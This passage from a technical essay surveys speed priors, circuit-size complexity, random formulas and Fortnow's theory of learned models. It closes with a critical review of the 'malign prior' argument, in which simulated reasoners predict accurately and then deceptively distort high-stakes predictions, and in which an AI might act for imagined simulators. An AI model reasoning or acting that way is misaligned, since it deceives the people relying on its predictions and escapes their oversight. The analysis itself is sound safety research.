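Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that M gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. His alternative starts from an algorithm he named FAST, which runs programs in the phases of Levin's search but records whatever they print instead of looking for a particular result. FAST produces every string with Kt of at most k within about 2^(k+1) steps.

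Schmidhuber then adds a postulate about probability. Consider all strings that the most efficient way of computing everything can't produce within time t. Their total probability, he proposes, should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase of FAST takes about twice as long as the one before, so it should get half the probability. Within a phase, each program has its usual weight of 2^(-l). The speed prior is therefore

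S(x) = Σ 2^(-i) × (the sum of 2^(-l) over the programs that print x in phase i)

where the outer sum runs over all phases i.

A program of length l and runtime t first prints x in a phase close to l + log t, which has a probability of about 2^(-l) / t. The program's own weight contributes another factor of 2^(-l). Filan and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, the speed prior is

S(x) = Σ 2^(-2l) / t

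The speed prior thus counts length twice and the logarithm of runtime once. Despite its name, it gives runtime less weight relative to length than the Levin prior does. In the example of the primes, the division program's total is 120 + 2 log n and the sieve's is 160 + log n, so the sieve's is lower only when n exceeds 2^40, about 1.1 trillion. Hutter describes the speed prior as related to Kt as Solomonoff's probability is related to K, but this is only roughly true because the speed prior counts length twice.

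The postulate comes from a speculation about physics. Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who computes all possible universes, has limited resources and therefore uses FAST. Observers in one of these universes can't tell which phase they are in, but they should consider phases that require more computation less likely. Schmidhuber infers that events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, must follow a short and fast pseudorandom algorithm. He also infers that the universe has a probability of at most 2^(-n) of lasting 2^n times as long as it has so far, provided its early states weren't unusually hard to compute. He acknowledges that no empirical evidence shows a pattern in such decays, and that nobody can verify the prediction about the universe's duration. This speculation is a weak basis for a learning rule, although a runtime penalty might be useful for other reasons.

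Running every program for every length of time is impractical, so *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) defines a fixed-length speed prior that is computable in finite time. Forum writers use "speed prior" more loosely for any penalty on runtime, including penalties meant to guard against deceptive AI models.

### Prediction and computing time

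For fourteen years, nobody had shown how well a speed prior predicts data, except data drawn from a prior like Schmidhuber's. Filan and colleagues gave the first results for other data, covering both S_Kt and Schmidhuber's prior. They also showed that S_Kt assigns a total probability of at most 1/t to the strings that no program can compute within t steps. A prior can therefore satisfy the kind of bound Schmidhuber wanted without penalizing length twice.

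Suppose that a 100-bit program generates a sequence and takes n² steps to print the first n bits. Its weight in S_Kt is 2^(-100) / n², so the total loss over n predictions is at most

100 + 2 log n

bits. Over a million predictions this is about 140 bits. Each wrong guess costs at least one bit, because the predictor gave the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less, so there are at most about 140 errors. The corresponding limits are 100 errors for M and about 240 for Schmidhuber's prior, if the constants are small enough to ignore. In general, the limit for both speed priors grows with the logarithm of n when the sequence takes polynomial time to compute, whereas the limit for M stays fixed.

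S_Kt also has a guarantee for noisy data from any source whose probabilities are computable in polynomial time to within a constant factor. Over n predictions, its expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows the source by at most O(√(n log n)). If each loss lies between 0 and 1, the average excess per prediction goes to zero. Unlike an earlier method by Vovk, S_Kt doesn't require the user to choose a particular polynomial in advance.

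The same proof fails for Schmidhuber's prior. A program that prints noisy data has to include the outcomes of the noise, and the prior penalizes it twice for those bits, which roughly squares the probabilities. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, squaring would turn odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. Filan and colleagues suspect that no comparable guarantee holds for Schmidhuber's prior on noisy data, but they leave the question open.

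On the other hand, Schmidhuber's prior is easier to compute. Filan and colleagues give the following upper limits on the time needed to approximate each prior to any fixed relative accuracy, as the string gets longer:

| Prior | Any string | Sequence that takes polynomial time to compute |
|---|---|---|
| S_Kt | doubly exponential | exponential |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | exponential | polynomial |

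The difference arises because there are so many long programs. With a single penalty for length, the upper bound on the combined weight of all programs longer than k bits falls only as 1/k, so an accurate estimate may need a huge number of phases. With the double penalty, the weight remaining after k phases is at most 2^(-k).

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time on every string. The proof uses Putnam's construction of a sequence on which a given predictor is always wrong. If the prior could be computed in polynomial time, so could this sequence. But the loss bound allows only logarithmically many errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

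### Why the logarithm of runtime?

The best argument for a logarithmic penalty on runtime is that it matches the work of searching. For a searcher with no hints, adding one bit to the program or doubling its runtime doubles the work. The sum l + log t therefore measures program length and runtime in the same unit, and nobody has to choose how to weigh bits against steps.

But this argument is only about which programs a searcher finds first. A slow explanation isn't less likely to be true just because it takes longer to find. Levin partly connects search time to correctness when he remarks that the short programs in Solomonoff's theory run about as fast as the process that generated the data. If that process was fast, a runtime penalty only slightly reduces the weight of the correct explanation, while greatly reducing the weight of slow rivals.

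One objection to a logarithmic penalty on runtime is that the energy and machine time a program uses grow in direct proportion to its runtime. The penalty for running 34 years instead of one second is only about 30 bits, which understates the difference for a user waiting for the answer.

Schmidhuber's procedure for sampling from the speed prior, GUESS, runs into this difficulty. GUESS draws a time budget of 2^i steps with probability 2^(-i), then halves the remaining budget whenever the program reads another random bit. Each possible value of i adds 2^(-i) × 2^i = 1 to the average initial budget, so the average is infinite. Schmidhuber notes that the expected runtime is unbounded. This is hard to reconcile with a Great Programmer who has limited resources. A somewhat steeper logarithmic penalty, such as two bits per doubling of the budget instead of one, would make the average finite.

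A linear charge instead adds a fixed number of bits per step. This corresponds to a computation that is equally likely to be interrupted at every step, so its chance of finishing falls exponentially with runtime. At a rate of one bit per million steps, the sieve overtakes the division program at n ≈ 4,500 instead of about a million. The rate is arbitrary, though, and a machine a thousand times faster would move the crossover to about 141,000. Under a logarithmic charge, the faster machine reduces every program's charge by 10 bits, so the ranking doesn't change.

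The logarithmic penalty does depend on the machine in another way. If one machine needs t² steps to imitate t steps of another, log t doubles, and the crossover for the primes falls from n = 2^20 to n = 2^10. The penalty is still reasonable for a searcher who has to try programs one after another. A linear penalty is more natural where every step uses a separate resource, as in a circuit, which needs gates for each step.

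## Circuit size beside program length and runtime

A circuit needs gates for each step of a computation, so its size depends on runtime as well as program length. Circuit size can rank functions very differently from K or Kt. The oldest general result about circuit size is a counting argument from 1949.

### Shannon's count

In *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949), Claude Shannon studied how to find the best circuit that meets given operating conditions. He showed that most functions of n bits need at least about 2^n/n gates, according to *Circuit Complexity and the Polytime Hierarchy* (Beame and Sabharwal, 2004).

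There are too few small circuits to compute every function. There are 2^128 functions of seven bits. Any NAND circuit with seven inputs can be built one gate at a time, connecting each gate to two of the inputs or earlier gates. The first gate has 28 possible pairs (including pairs that use one input twice), the second has 36, and so on. Multiplying these numbers together, and allowing for the choice of output, gives at most about 2^119 circuits with 17 gates or fewer. Each circuit computes one function, so these circuits cover fewer than one function in 400. All the others need at least 18 gates, which is close to 2^7/7, or about 18.3.

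For larger n, specifying a circuit of g gates takes about g log g bits. Naming two sources for each gate would take about 2 log g bits per gate, but the order in which the gates are listed doesn't matter, which saves nearly half. A function's table has 2^n bits, so for most functions g log g must be at least about 2^n, and g at least about 2^n/n. Beame and Sabharwal also cite a 1965 theorem by Lupanov that every function has a circuit with only slightly more than 2^n/n gates. Most functions therefore need about as many gates as the hardest ones. With 64 input bits, that is about 2^58 gates, or 2.9 × 10^17.

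The count doesn't identify any particular hard function, and proving that a given function needs many gates is much more difficult. *A 4n Lower Bound on the Combinational Complexity* (Zwick, 1991) proves a lower bound of 4n gates, minus a constant, for functions such as whether the number of 1s in an n-bit input is divisible by 3, assuming XOR isn't available as a single gate. For 64 bits, the bound is roughly 250 gates.

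### Unrolling a program into a circuit

A circuit can simulate a program running on a Turing machine by computing a table in which each row shows the tape after one step. In t steps the machine can reach at most about t cells, so the table has about t² entries. Each entry depends only on a few neighbouring entries in the row above, so a small block of gates can compute it. The same block design works for every entry, and the whole circuit needs about t² blocks.

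Most of these blocks just copy a cell that the machine didn't touch. A standard improvement rearranges the computation so that the machine's head moves on a schedule that doesn't depend on the input. The rearranged computation takes about t log t steps, but the head's position at each step is known in advance, so one block per step is enough. A computation of t steps therefore unrolls into about t log t gates, times a constant. For 2^20 steps, t log t is about 21 million.

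The resulting circuit handles only one input length, because it has a fixed number of input wires. A program that sorts lists of any length corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length. The circuits in a family need not resemble each other, and computer scientists call such a model non-uniform. For example, let the answer on every n-bit input be 1 if the nth program eventually halts and 0 if it doesn't. Each circuit only has to return a constant, which takes a couple of gates. Yet no program can compute the answers for all n, since that would solve the halting problem. Beame and Sabharwal note that circuit families of polynomial size can solve some undecidable problems.

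### A prior over circuits

Wyeth and Sturtivant use circuits to build a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory. They treat a string as the output table of a function, so a circuit computes the string if it returns the right bit for every position. Sampling from their prior means choosing a number of gates g, for which they had in mind the probability 2^(-(g+1)), and then choosing a circuit uniformly at random from those with g gates.

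A single circuit's weight is 2^(-(g+1)) divided by the number of circuits with g gates. Its code length is the negative base-2 logarithm of that weight. With seven inputs, a three-gate circuit for the OR of two of them has a code length of at most about 23 bits, and a 17-gate circuit at most about 137. Under a uniform prior, every function would have a code length of 128 bits. Most of the 137 bits come from choosing the wiring, and only 18 from the explicit penalty on size.

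Wyeth and Sturtivant then study a predictor that uses the smallest circuit consistent with the bits seen so far. Whenever it predicts wrongly, the smallest circuit that fits the data must grow by at least one gate, so the predictor makes at most g errors on a function of circuit size g. If the function comes from their prior with the probabilities above, the predictor makes at most 9 errors with a probability of at least 99.9%, however long the table is. They also prove that a function of size g causes at least g/(2n) errors, because a circuit can correct one entry in a table for n-bit inputs with at most 2n additional gates, by checking whether the input is the exceptional one. Both results leave out cases in which two equally small circuits disagree, and Wyeth and Sturtivant have only a weak bound on how often this happens.

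Measuring complexity by circuit size avoids two of the difficulties with Solomonoff's prior. A computer can find the smallest circuit for a given function by trying circuits in order of size, since none of them runs forever. Circuit size also doesn't require choosing a universal machine.

Wyeth and Sturtivant's theory needs a separate prior for each input length, and someone still has to choose how likely each circuit size is. They compare this choice to the choice of universal machine, but they don't prove that its effect is limited. They found no useful way to extend the prior to infinite sequences. Their error bounds are only loosely analogous to Levin's coding theorem. A function could still get most of its weight from a very large number of big circuits.

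Trying all circuits also quickly becomes impractical, since there are up to about 2^119 candidates with 17 gates and seven inputs. Deciding whether a given table has a circuit of a given size is called the minimum circuit size problem. Ilango writes in *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* that whether this problem is NP-complete has been an open question since Levin's work on NP-completeness. He gives what he considers the strongest evidence so far that it is.

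Wyeth and Sturtivant believe that deep learning is a search over circuits, and that gradient descent searches circuits more easily than programs. They propose an experiment to test whether trained networks sample functions roughly according to the circuit prior, but did not run it.

### Random formulas

Wyeth and Sturtivant choose to favour small circuits. Research on random formulas shows that a similar preference can arise without any penalty on size. A formula is a circuit in which each gate's output goes to only one other gate, so it forms a tree. The leaves are variables or their negations, and each gate is an AND or an OR.

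In 1997, Hanno Lefmann and Petr Savický considered all such trees with m gates, gave them equal probability, and let m go to infinity. One might expect enormous random formulas to compute mostly complicated functions. Instead, the probability of each function settles at a fixed value, which I will write as Q(f) to distinguish it from the neural network prior P(f), and simple functions get most of the total. Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues (2003), in *And/Or trees revisited*, calculated these values exactly for two variables:

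| Function | Q(f) |
|---|---|
| always 1 | 0.209 |
| a single variable | 0.067 |
| OR | 0.038 |
| XOR | 0.0023 |

OR is about 17 times as likely as XOR here, compared with 26 times in the two-neuron network. With three variables, the constant 1 has a probability of 0.165. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the variables are 1, has a probability of 8.1 × 10^(-8), so the constant is about two million times as likely.

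The preference arises because most of a large formula has no effect on its output. If the root gate is an OR and one of its inputs is the leaf x_1, the rest of the formula matters only when x_1 = 0. If the next gate down is an AND that also has the leaf x_1 as an input, it outputs 0 in those cases, so everything below it is irrelevant. Chauvin and colleagues prune these irrelevant parts and find that what remains is almost certainly finite, even when the formula is infinite. This resembles the 20-bit programs in which only the first 8 bits affected the output.

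Lefmann and Savický also bounded Q(f) in terms of L(f), the number of leaves in the smallest formula for f. With the improvement by Chauvin and colleagues, the bounds for n variables are

(1/4) × (1/(8n))^L(f) ≤ Q(f) ≤ e^(−c L(f)/n²)

where c is a positive constant, and the upper bound also has a factor close to 1 when n is large. With seven variables, the lower bound implies that each leaf costs at most 5.8 bits. The upper bound is much weaker, since it guarantees only about c/34 bits per leaf. Lefmann and Savický had n³ in place of n².

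The two bounds nearly meet if f stays the same while the number of available variables grows. In this case, as Broutin and Mailler (2015) report in *And/Or trees*, Kozik proved that Q(f) is of the order of

1/n^(L(f)+1)

so every additional leaf costs about log n bits. However, the result hides a constant that depends on f. The measure is also formula size, which can be much greater than circuit size because a formula can't reuse an intermediate result. The parity of 64 bits takes 252 NAND gates as a circuit, but by a theorem of Khrapchenko it takes at least 4,096 leaves as a formula of ANDs and ORs.

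Shannon's counting argument shows that if all Boolean functions are equally likely, almost every one has close to the maximum complexity. *No Shannon Effect Induced by And/Or Trees*, by Genitrini, Gittenberger and Mailler, shows that this doesn't happen when all formulas are equally likely.

The result depends on how one draws the formulas. Broutin and Mailler show that if the distance from the root to the nearest leaf grows without bound as the trees grow, the probability of every function except the two constants tends to zero. Random binary search trees, a common model in computer science, have this property. *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas* describes the opposite case, in which Savický grew formulas step by step in a way that made all functions equally likely in the limit. Drawing formulas at random therefore doesn't guarantee a preference for simple functions.

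### KT: program length plus runtime

The closest link between circuit size and programs is a variant of Levin complexity called KT. Allender, Buhrman and colleagues (2005), in *Power from Random Strings*, define it with two changes to Kt. The program no longer has to print the whole string x. It only has to give the correct bit for any position i. And the cost includes the whole runtime t instead of its logarithm:

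KT(x) = min (l + t)

Here l is again the length of the program, and t is the longest it takes for any position. The program can look up individual bits of its own description, so t can be much smaller than the length of x. This makes KT suitable for functions. If x is the table of a function of 64 bits, it has 2^64 entries, but a program can compute any single entry quickly.

Allender and colleagues prove that KT and circuit size are polynomially related, meaning that each is at most a fixed power of the other, apart from terms that grow very slowly with the length of x. Unrolling a program and building its description into the circuit converts the program to a circuit. Their simple construction for machines with direct access to the input takes about t³ gates instead of t log t. In the other direction, a program can contain a description of the circuit and evaluate it gate by gate. For a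 circuit of size m with n inputs, the description takes about m(log m + log n) bits and the evaluation takes about m² log m steps.

This relation is too coarse to rank functions of similar size. For functions of 64 bits, ignoring the constants, a KT of 1,000 is compatible with a circuit of about 10^12 gates, and a circuit of 1,000 gates is compatible with a KT of about 16 million. Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that KT and circuit size measure different things.

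The theorem also needed a correction. In 2024 a reader, Alexey Milovanov, pointed out that a circuit that always returns 0 has constant size, whereas the program for a string of zeros must also specify where the string ends. Allender and van Melkebeek (2024), in *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size*, replied that circuit size should include the number of inputs. They maintain that both directions of the theorem hold under that definition.

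Allender and colleagues found that K and Kt also correspond to circuit size if the circuits have more powerful gates. If a single gate can decide whether a program halts, the size of the smallest circuit is roughly K. If the gate instead solves a hardest problem among those solvable in exponential time, the size is roughly Kt. These correspondences, too, hold only up to a polynomial. They help explain why a slow computation adds so little to Kt, since one of these gates can do an exponential amount of work.

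*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) reports a theorem by Goldberg and Kabanets that a fast algorithm for computing KT correctly on every string would yield an agnostic learner. Such a learner tries to do nearly as well as the best function in a class, even if none fits the data perfectly. It wouldn't need to know how the inputs are distributed, provided that some efficient procedure can sample them.

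### Two functions of 64 bits

A pair of functions shows how far the measures can disagree. Both take 64 bits and return one.

Function A uses only the first ten bits of its input to look up the answer in a random table. The table has 1,024 entries and no pattern, so a program for A needs about 1,024 bits. Function B treats the input as the state of a small machine, applies a simple update rule 2^20 times, and returns one bit of the final state. We assume a program for B takes 200 bits and one update takes 300 gates.

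A needs at most 378 gates if any two-input gate is available. Any function of ten bits equals

g XOR (a AND h)

where a is one of the inputs, and g and h are functions of the other nine. Removing seven inputs in this way takes 127 such splits, which use 254 gates and leave only functions of three bits. Another 124 gates are enough to build every function of three bits, apart from negations, which the later gates can absorb.

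B needs about 315 million gates if one simply builds 2^20 copies of the update. For the runtimes, suppose that a lookup takes 2^10 steps and so does an update, which gives B a total of 2^30 steps. The scores are then as follows, with lower values meaning simpler functions:

| Measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 1,024 | 200 |
| Length + log runtime, as in Kt | 1,034 | 230 |
| Length + runtime, as in KT | 2,048 | about 1.07 billion |
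| Gates | at most 378 | about 315 million, unrolled |

The Solomonoff prior gives B 2^824 times the weight of A, and the Levin prior gives B 2^804 times the weight of A. The Levin prior would favour A only if B ran for more than 2^834 steps. KT and gate count favour A by a wide margin because they count every update.

The figures for B are upper limits, and a shortcut could make them much smaller. Suppose each new bit of the state is the XOR of some of the old bits. Applying such a rule twice gives another rule of the same kind, and so does applying it 2^20 times. The final bit is then the XOR of at most 64 input bits, which takes at most 63 gates, so B would have a smaller circuit than most choices of A.

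If the update mixes the bits in a more complicated way, there may be no shortcut, but nobody can prove this in general. Shannon's counting argument can't show that a typical 200-bit program needs more than about 18 gates, because there are only 2^200 such programs and there may be as many circuits with 64 inputs and about 18 gates. The known lower bounds for specific functions are also far below 315 million gates.

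A shortcut might also exist only for 64-bit inputs, since a circuit family can use a different trick for each input length. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds*, Tell (2025) remarks that such savings would seem odd for natural functions, but he says only that one may hope for a theorem ruling them out. The ranking by gate count therefore depends on a conjecture that B has a large circuit, which is reasonable for a suitable update rule.

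### Short inputs hide runtime

The ranking changes if B has only ten input bits and the other 54 bits of its starting state are fixed at zero. B then has 1,024 possible inputs, so someone could run all the updates for each input and record the answers in a table. By the same construction as for A, a circuit of at most 378 gates can return any entry. Building the table takes about 2^40 steps, but circuit size doesn't include the work of finding the circuit.

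B's program is still about 200 bits long and runs for 2^30 steps. The Solomonoff and Levin priors therefore assign restricted B almost the same probability as before, still far more than they assign a random table on ten input bits. Gate count, however, no longer reliably distinguishes the two functions.

A long computation can't push circuit size much above 2^n/n, because a circuit can always implement the function as a lookup table. By this estimate, a table takes fewer gates than unrolling B for inputs of up to about 33 bits. Many measurements of P(f) use functions of seven bits, where the limit is so low that experiments can reveal almost nothing about how a prior over circuits treats long computations.

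### The description length of a circuit

A large circuit can have a short description. Listing every wire in the unrolled version of B would take about 18 billion bits, because each of its 315 million gates has two inputs and specifying the source of each input takes about 28 bits. But the circuit is one block of 300 gates repeated 2^20 times, so a program can print it from a description of the block and the number of repetitions, which takes about 200 bits.

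A function with a small circuit always has a fairly short program, at least for inputs of one fixed length, because the circuit itself has a short description. The description only has to list each gate's type and its two sources, which takes at most about 8,200 bits for a circuit with 378 gates and 64 inputs.

The weight that a prior over circuits gives B therefore depends on how the prior generates circuits. If it chooses the wires of every gate independently, the unrolled circuit has a weight of around 2^(-18 billion). If it draws one block and a number of repetitions, the same circuit can have a weight close to 2^(-200), which is about what the Solomonoff prior gives it. A feed-forward network corresponds to the first case, because it applies each layer once, with separate weights, and so would need separate weights for every update. A looped network corresponds to the second, because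 it applies the same weights repeatedly and needs weights for only one update.

### Fortnow's account of learned models

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow has described trained models in similar terms. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, sets aside the details of networks and treats a learned model as a probability distribution over texts. His summary in *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026) gives the model three properties:

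- An efficient algorithm can compute the probability of any given text, and also the total probability of all texts that come before it in alphabetical order.
- The algorithm is non-uniform, because developers train new weights as data and technology change, instead of using one fixed procedure for problems of every size.
- Every text has at least some minimum probability, which may be exponentially small. The softmax function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities never returns zero.

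Computing a distribution's probabilities is a stronger requirement than sampling from it. For example, multiplying two random large primes is easy, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute the probability of a given product, since this seems to require factoring it. Real-world data may come from processes that are easy to run but whose output probabilities are hard to compute. Fortnow argues that a model handles such processes by treating what it can't compute as random, much as people treat a coin toss as random instead of calculating the coin's motion.

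Fortnow's main theorem makes this precise for pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a longer string. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines them so that no polynomial-time test can tell their outputs from truly random strings with more than a negligible advantage, even with an additional advice string for each input size. The advice matters because a model's trained weights could play that role. Fortnow shows that if a learned model describes the generator's outputs at least as well as the uniform distribution does, the model must be essentially uniform.

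This is because a model whose distribution differed noticeably from the uniform one could be used to distinguish the generator's outputs from truly random strings. Its average loss in bits would be noticeably higher than the uniform distribution's on truly random strings but, by assumption, no higher on the generator's outputs. Someone could therefore tell where a few strings came from by computing the model's loss on them, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator. The minimum probability ensures that a few enormous losses can't dominate the average.

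Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns 100 random bits into 1,000. The Solomonoff prior gives each output a code length of at most about 100 bits plus the length of the generator's program, and the Levin prior adds only the logarithm of the runtime. A model of Fortnow's kind can't encode the outputs in noticeably fewer than 1,000 bits. Both priors give the short explanation a high weight, but finding it could require searching through 2^100 seeds. The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. It describes what a model can represent, not how likely random weights are to produce a particular function.

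Fortnow adds that current networks typically have about a hundred layers, so they can't carry out all polynomial-time computations in one pass. A function like B, which applies 2^20 updates in sequence, needs far more depth than that unless it has a shortcut. A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, or by writing a program and running it. It can then repeat the same update as many times as necessary without a new set of weights for each repetition.

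## Whether ideal priors favour agents with aims of their own, 2016–2020

The Solomonoff prior ignores runtime, so a short program keeps its high weight even if it simulates an entire world for billions of years. In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued, in *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, that some simulated worlds will contain intelligent inhabitants, who may have reasons to tamper with the predictions of anyone who uses the prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) restates the argument and answers several objections. In this debate, a prior is malign if such inhabitants substantially influence predictions that people act on.

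### The argument in six premises

Suppose that people feed a camera's recordings to a predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, and then base an important decision on what it predicts next. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate whole worlds. Christiano expects that even Turing machines with two to four internal states can do this. This premise needs free runtime, because a world may have to run for an enormous number of steps before anything intelligent evolves in it.
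2. Some of these worlds produce reasoners with preferences, whom Christiano and Xu call consequentialists. Over time they gain control of much of their world.
3. Some of the reasoners discover that their world has simple laws. They infer that programs simulating it have noticeable weight in the prior, so events in their world can affect predictions elsewhere.
4. They work out which places in their world a short program would be likely to read as its output, and which predictions matter to people in other worlds. They then write the matching data in those places.
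5. As long as the output agrees with the camera, the program keeps its weight. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, the reasoners change the output to suit their own aims.
6. Programs with such reasoners are at least as short as the best honest program for the same data, so they have a large share of the total weight.

Xu illustrates the last premise with an invented programming language in which every character must appear ten times in a row, except inside quotation marks. Most programs in this language are shortest when written normally inside quotation marks and run with a command that executes quoted text. The shortest program for a task can therefore work by running something with quite different properties, which could be a simulated civilization.

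### Counting the bits

A benign program for the camera's data might simulate our universe and report what the camera records. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also specify where the camera is and how to turn its physical state into bits. These extra instructions could take many bits, because the laws of physics don't single out one camera on one planet.

A program with reasoners doesn't have to specify the camera. The reasoners find it by simulating other worlds, which adds to the program's runtime instead of its length. The program does have to specify where to read its output, but the reasoners can write in whichever places are easiest to specify. The program's advantage is reduced because only some reasoners will try this, and those who do may have many predictions to choose from.

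The following figures are invented, but they show what the conclusion depends on:

| What the program has to specify | Honest program | Program with reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the world | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Where and how to read the output | 300 bits | 60 bits |
| That the reasoners try (1 in 1,000) | none | 10 bits |
| Which of a trillion predictions they target | none | 40 bits |
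| Total | 400 bits | 210 bits |

Here the program with reasoners has 2^190 times the weight of the honest one. If specifying the camera took 100 bits instead of 300, the honest program would total 200 bits and have about a thousand times the weight of the other.

Xu estimates some of these quantities for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The rule contains about 4 bytes of information in the most favourable language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 bytes for reading the output, and puts the total at perhaps 16 bytes (128 bits), with a reasonable range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are a guess, and the closest example Xu gives is a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related automaton, which is very far from intelligent life.

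By contrast, Xu thinks that the observations behind an important decision would contain at least a megabyte of raw information. But this doesn't show that the honest program is a megabyte long, since a short program can generate a lot of data. Xu acknowledges that this step in the reasoning may be backwards.

Reasoners also gain by ignoring predictions that don't matter to them. Xu guesses that they would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, those whose predictors use a universal machine on which the reasoners' own world has a short description. Perhaps one decision in a thousand would be important enough. Concentrating on cases that meet both conditions raises the weight of each by 30 to 40 bits.

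Another possible rival is a program without reasoners that searches simulated worlds for important predictions and prints the data behind them. In a discussion with Christiano, one critic estimated that this program would take about 30 bits, compared with a total of 96 bits for the alternative, in which reasoners evolve, guess how to control the output, decide to imitate important data and later lie. Christiano replied that a program able to recognize important predictions could be simplified into one that recognizes signals the reasoners had placed deliberately. The critic's ranges for the two estimates overlapped, and neither side could calculate the true numbers of bits. Premise 6 is therefore a conjecture, and the argument as a whole is only a sketch.

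### What a charge for runtime would change

The Levin prior divides each program's weight by its runtime, so all programs that take at least 10^100 steps have a combined weight of at most 10^(-100), or about 2^(-332). Suppose no world produces reasoners who finish their work in fewer steps. An honest program whose length and log runtime add up to 300 bits then has at least 2^32 times the combined weight of all the programs with reasoners.

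An honest program that needs 10,000 bits has no such protection, because a 200-bit program that runs reasoners for 10^100 steps totals only 532 bits under the Levin prior. A logarithmic runtime penalty therefore defeats the argument only if the honest explanation is short and reasonably fast. The penalty would also apply to an honest program that simulates our universe from the beginning.

A linear penalty is much larger. At one bit per million steps, 10^100 steps add a penalty of 10^94 bits. A program that lists a megabyte of observations needs only about eight million bits, so it would have far more weight than any of the simulated worlds. It would also have far more weight than a straightforward simulation of our universe, for the same reason. The best predictor would probably be a fast, approximate model of the camera and its surroundings. A linear penalty thus removes the simulated worlds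 of premise 1, but a fast model could still contain an agent of some other kind.

Xu considers only the logarithmic penalty, which Xu calls the "speed prior". Xu thinks it might reduce the weight of programs that contain reasoners, because they need a long time to gain control of their world, discover its laws and simulate other worlds. But a world with very fast reasoners might still get more weight than the alternatives.

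Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Xu's post, is more pessimistic and thinks the problem can also affect speed priors and neural networks. In Kosoy's version, a sufficiently intelligent AI can reason about what kinds of civilization are common and what they would want, without simulating them in detail. If the AI judges hypotheses only by how well they explain its own observations, it may conclude that it is inside a simulation, because the simulators' interest in important decision-makers explains why it observes the world from its particular position. It might then act on what it believes the simulators want.

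Such reasoning could be much faster than running a whole world, so penalising runtime might not prevent it. However, it requires an AI already capable of sophisticated reasoning about other universes, which is a much stronger assumption than the existence of a short program. Kosoy presents the case informally and leaves a mathematical analysis for later.

### Objections and replies

The inhabitants of a simulated world can't tell which part of it the program reads as output, or whether a given state counts as 0 or 1. Christiano's critic concluded that even extremely intelligent inhabitants could do no better than chance at controlling the output, so few would think it worth trying. Christiano replied that they could cover many possibilities at once, for example by writing data into the highest-energy events in their universe as well as into enormous structures. He thought a program was more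 likely to read one of these than a particular camera on Earth. This seems plausible, since an ordinary camera isn't designed to be easy to specify, but nobody has calculated how much weight either kind of program has.

Xu discusses a related timing problem. The simplest output rule would start reading at the first step, long before anyone evolves. But a very large starting time can have a short description, and an honest program also has to specify when the camera's recording begins.

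Xu also argues that a program which predicts well and then lies need not be longer than one that always predicts well, because it needs no instruction to switch. The program specifies only a world, and the reasoners in it decide when to lie. The penalty for that decision depends on the probability that they make it, as in the table, and could be just a few bits.

Civilizations pushing the same decision in different directions might cancel each other out. Xu answers that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so the simplest civilization that cares about a decision could have most of the influence. If a hundred civilizations were equally influential, each could act with a probability of 1%, so that they rarely interfere with one another. They would have to coordinate without communicating, which Xu suggests they could do by reasoning about each other's choices.

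The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise runtime, but the reasoners would still have to use computing power that could go to other things. Xu thinks they might still consider this worthwhile, because doing the computation once could give them influence in many worlds. They would need more computing power if they had to simulate another world's history very precisely. Xu therefore suggests, as a possible defence, using precise historical data to determine the universal machine for the prior. Reasoners who couldn't predict the choice of machine would lose much of the advantage of concentrating on a few predictors.

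### Does enough data remove the problem?

John Wentworth, in another review of Xu's post, argues that Solomonoff's own error bounds rule out lasting influence. Over a long enough sequence, no computable predictor does better than the Solomonoff prior, so reasoners can't keep distorting predictions without losing their weight. If the data are free of noise and the 400-bit honest program from the table predicts them correctly, the Solomonoff predictor makes at most about 400 wrong guesses in all, plus a constant that depends on the machine. A program that prints a false bit loses all its weight as soon as the true bit arrives.

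A commenter replied to Wentworth that malign agents could still make those few errors deliberately, lying only on important decisions for which no feedback arrives. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a similar case, in which people use a predictor to find out what a person in a sealed room will produce after a year of thought. They learn the true answer only when the year is over, and by then they may have acted on a false one. But the commenter thought the problem was unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

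Wentworth also points out that the guarantee covers only computable data sources, whereas Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so the guarantee no longer applies if the world reacts to the predictor's output. Wentworth regards this as a general problem with predictors that are part of the world they predict, and expects that solving it would also deal with the malign agents. The commenter doubts this, because replacing the Solomonoff prior with a predictor designed for such situations seems to leave the same problem.

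The debate has continued since 2020, and LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists contributions up to April 2025. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi thinks that a more general argument, which doesn't require Solomonoff induction, can replace the original. Cole Wyeth, a co-author of the circuit prior, became more sympathetic to the argument in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The Solomonoff prior ignores the fact that the predictor runs on a computer in the world it predicts. Wyeth thinks this omission makes an attack more credible, but still has many reservations about whether the attack would work.

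### Are the smallest circuits free of such agents?

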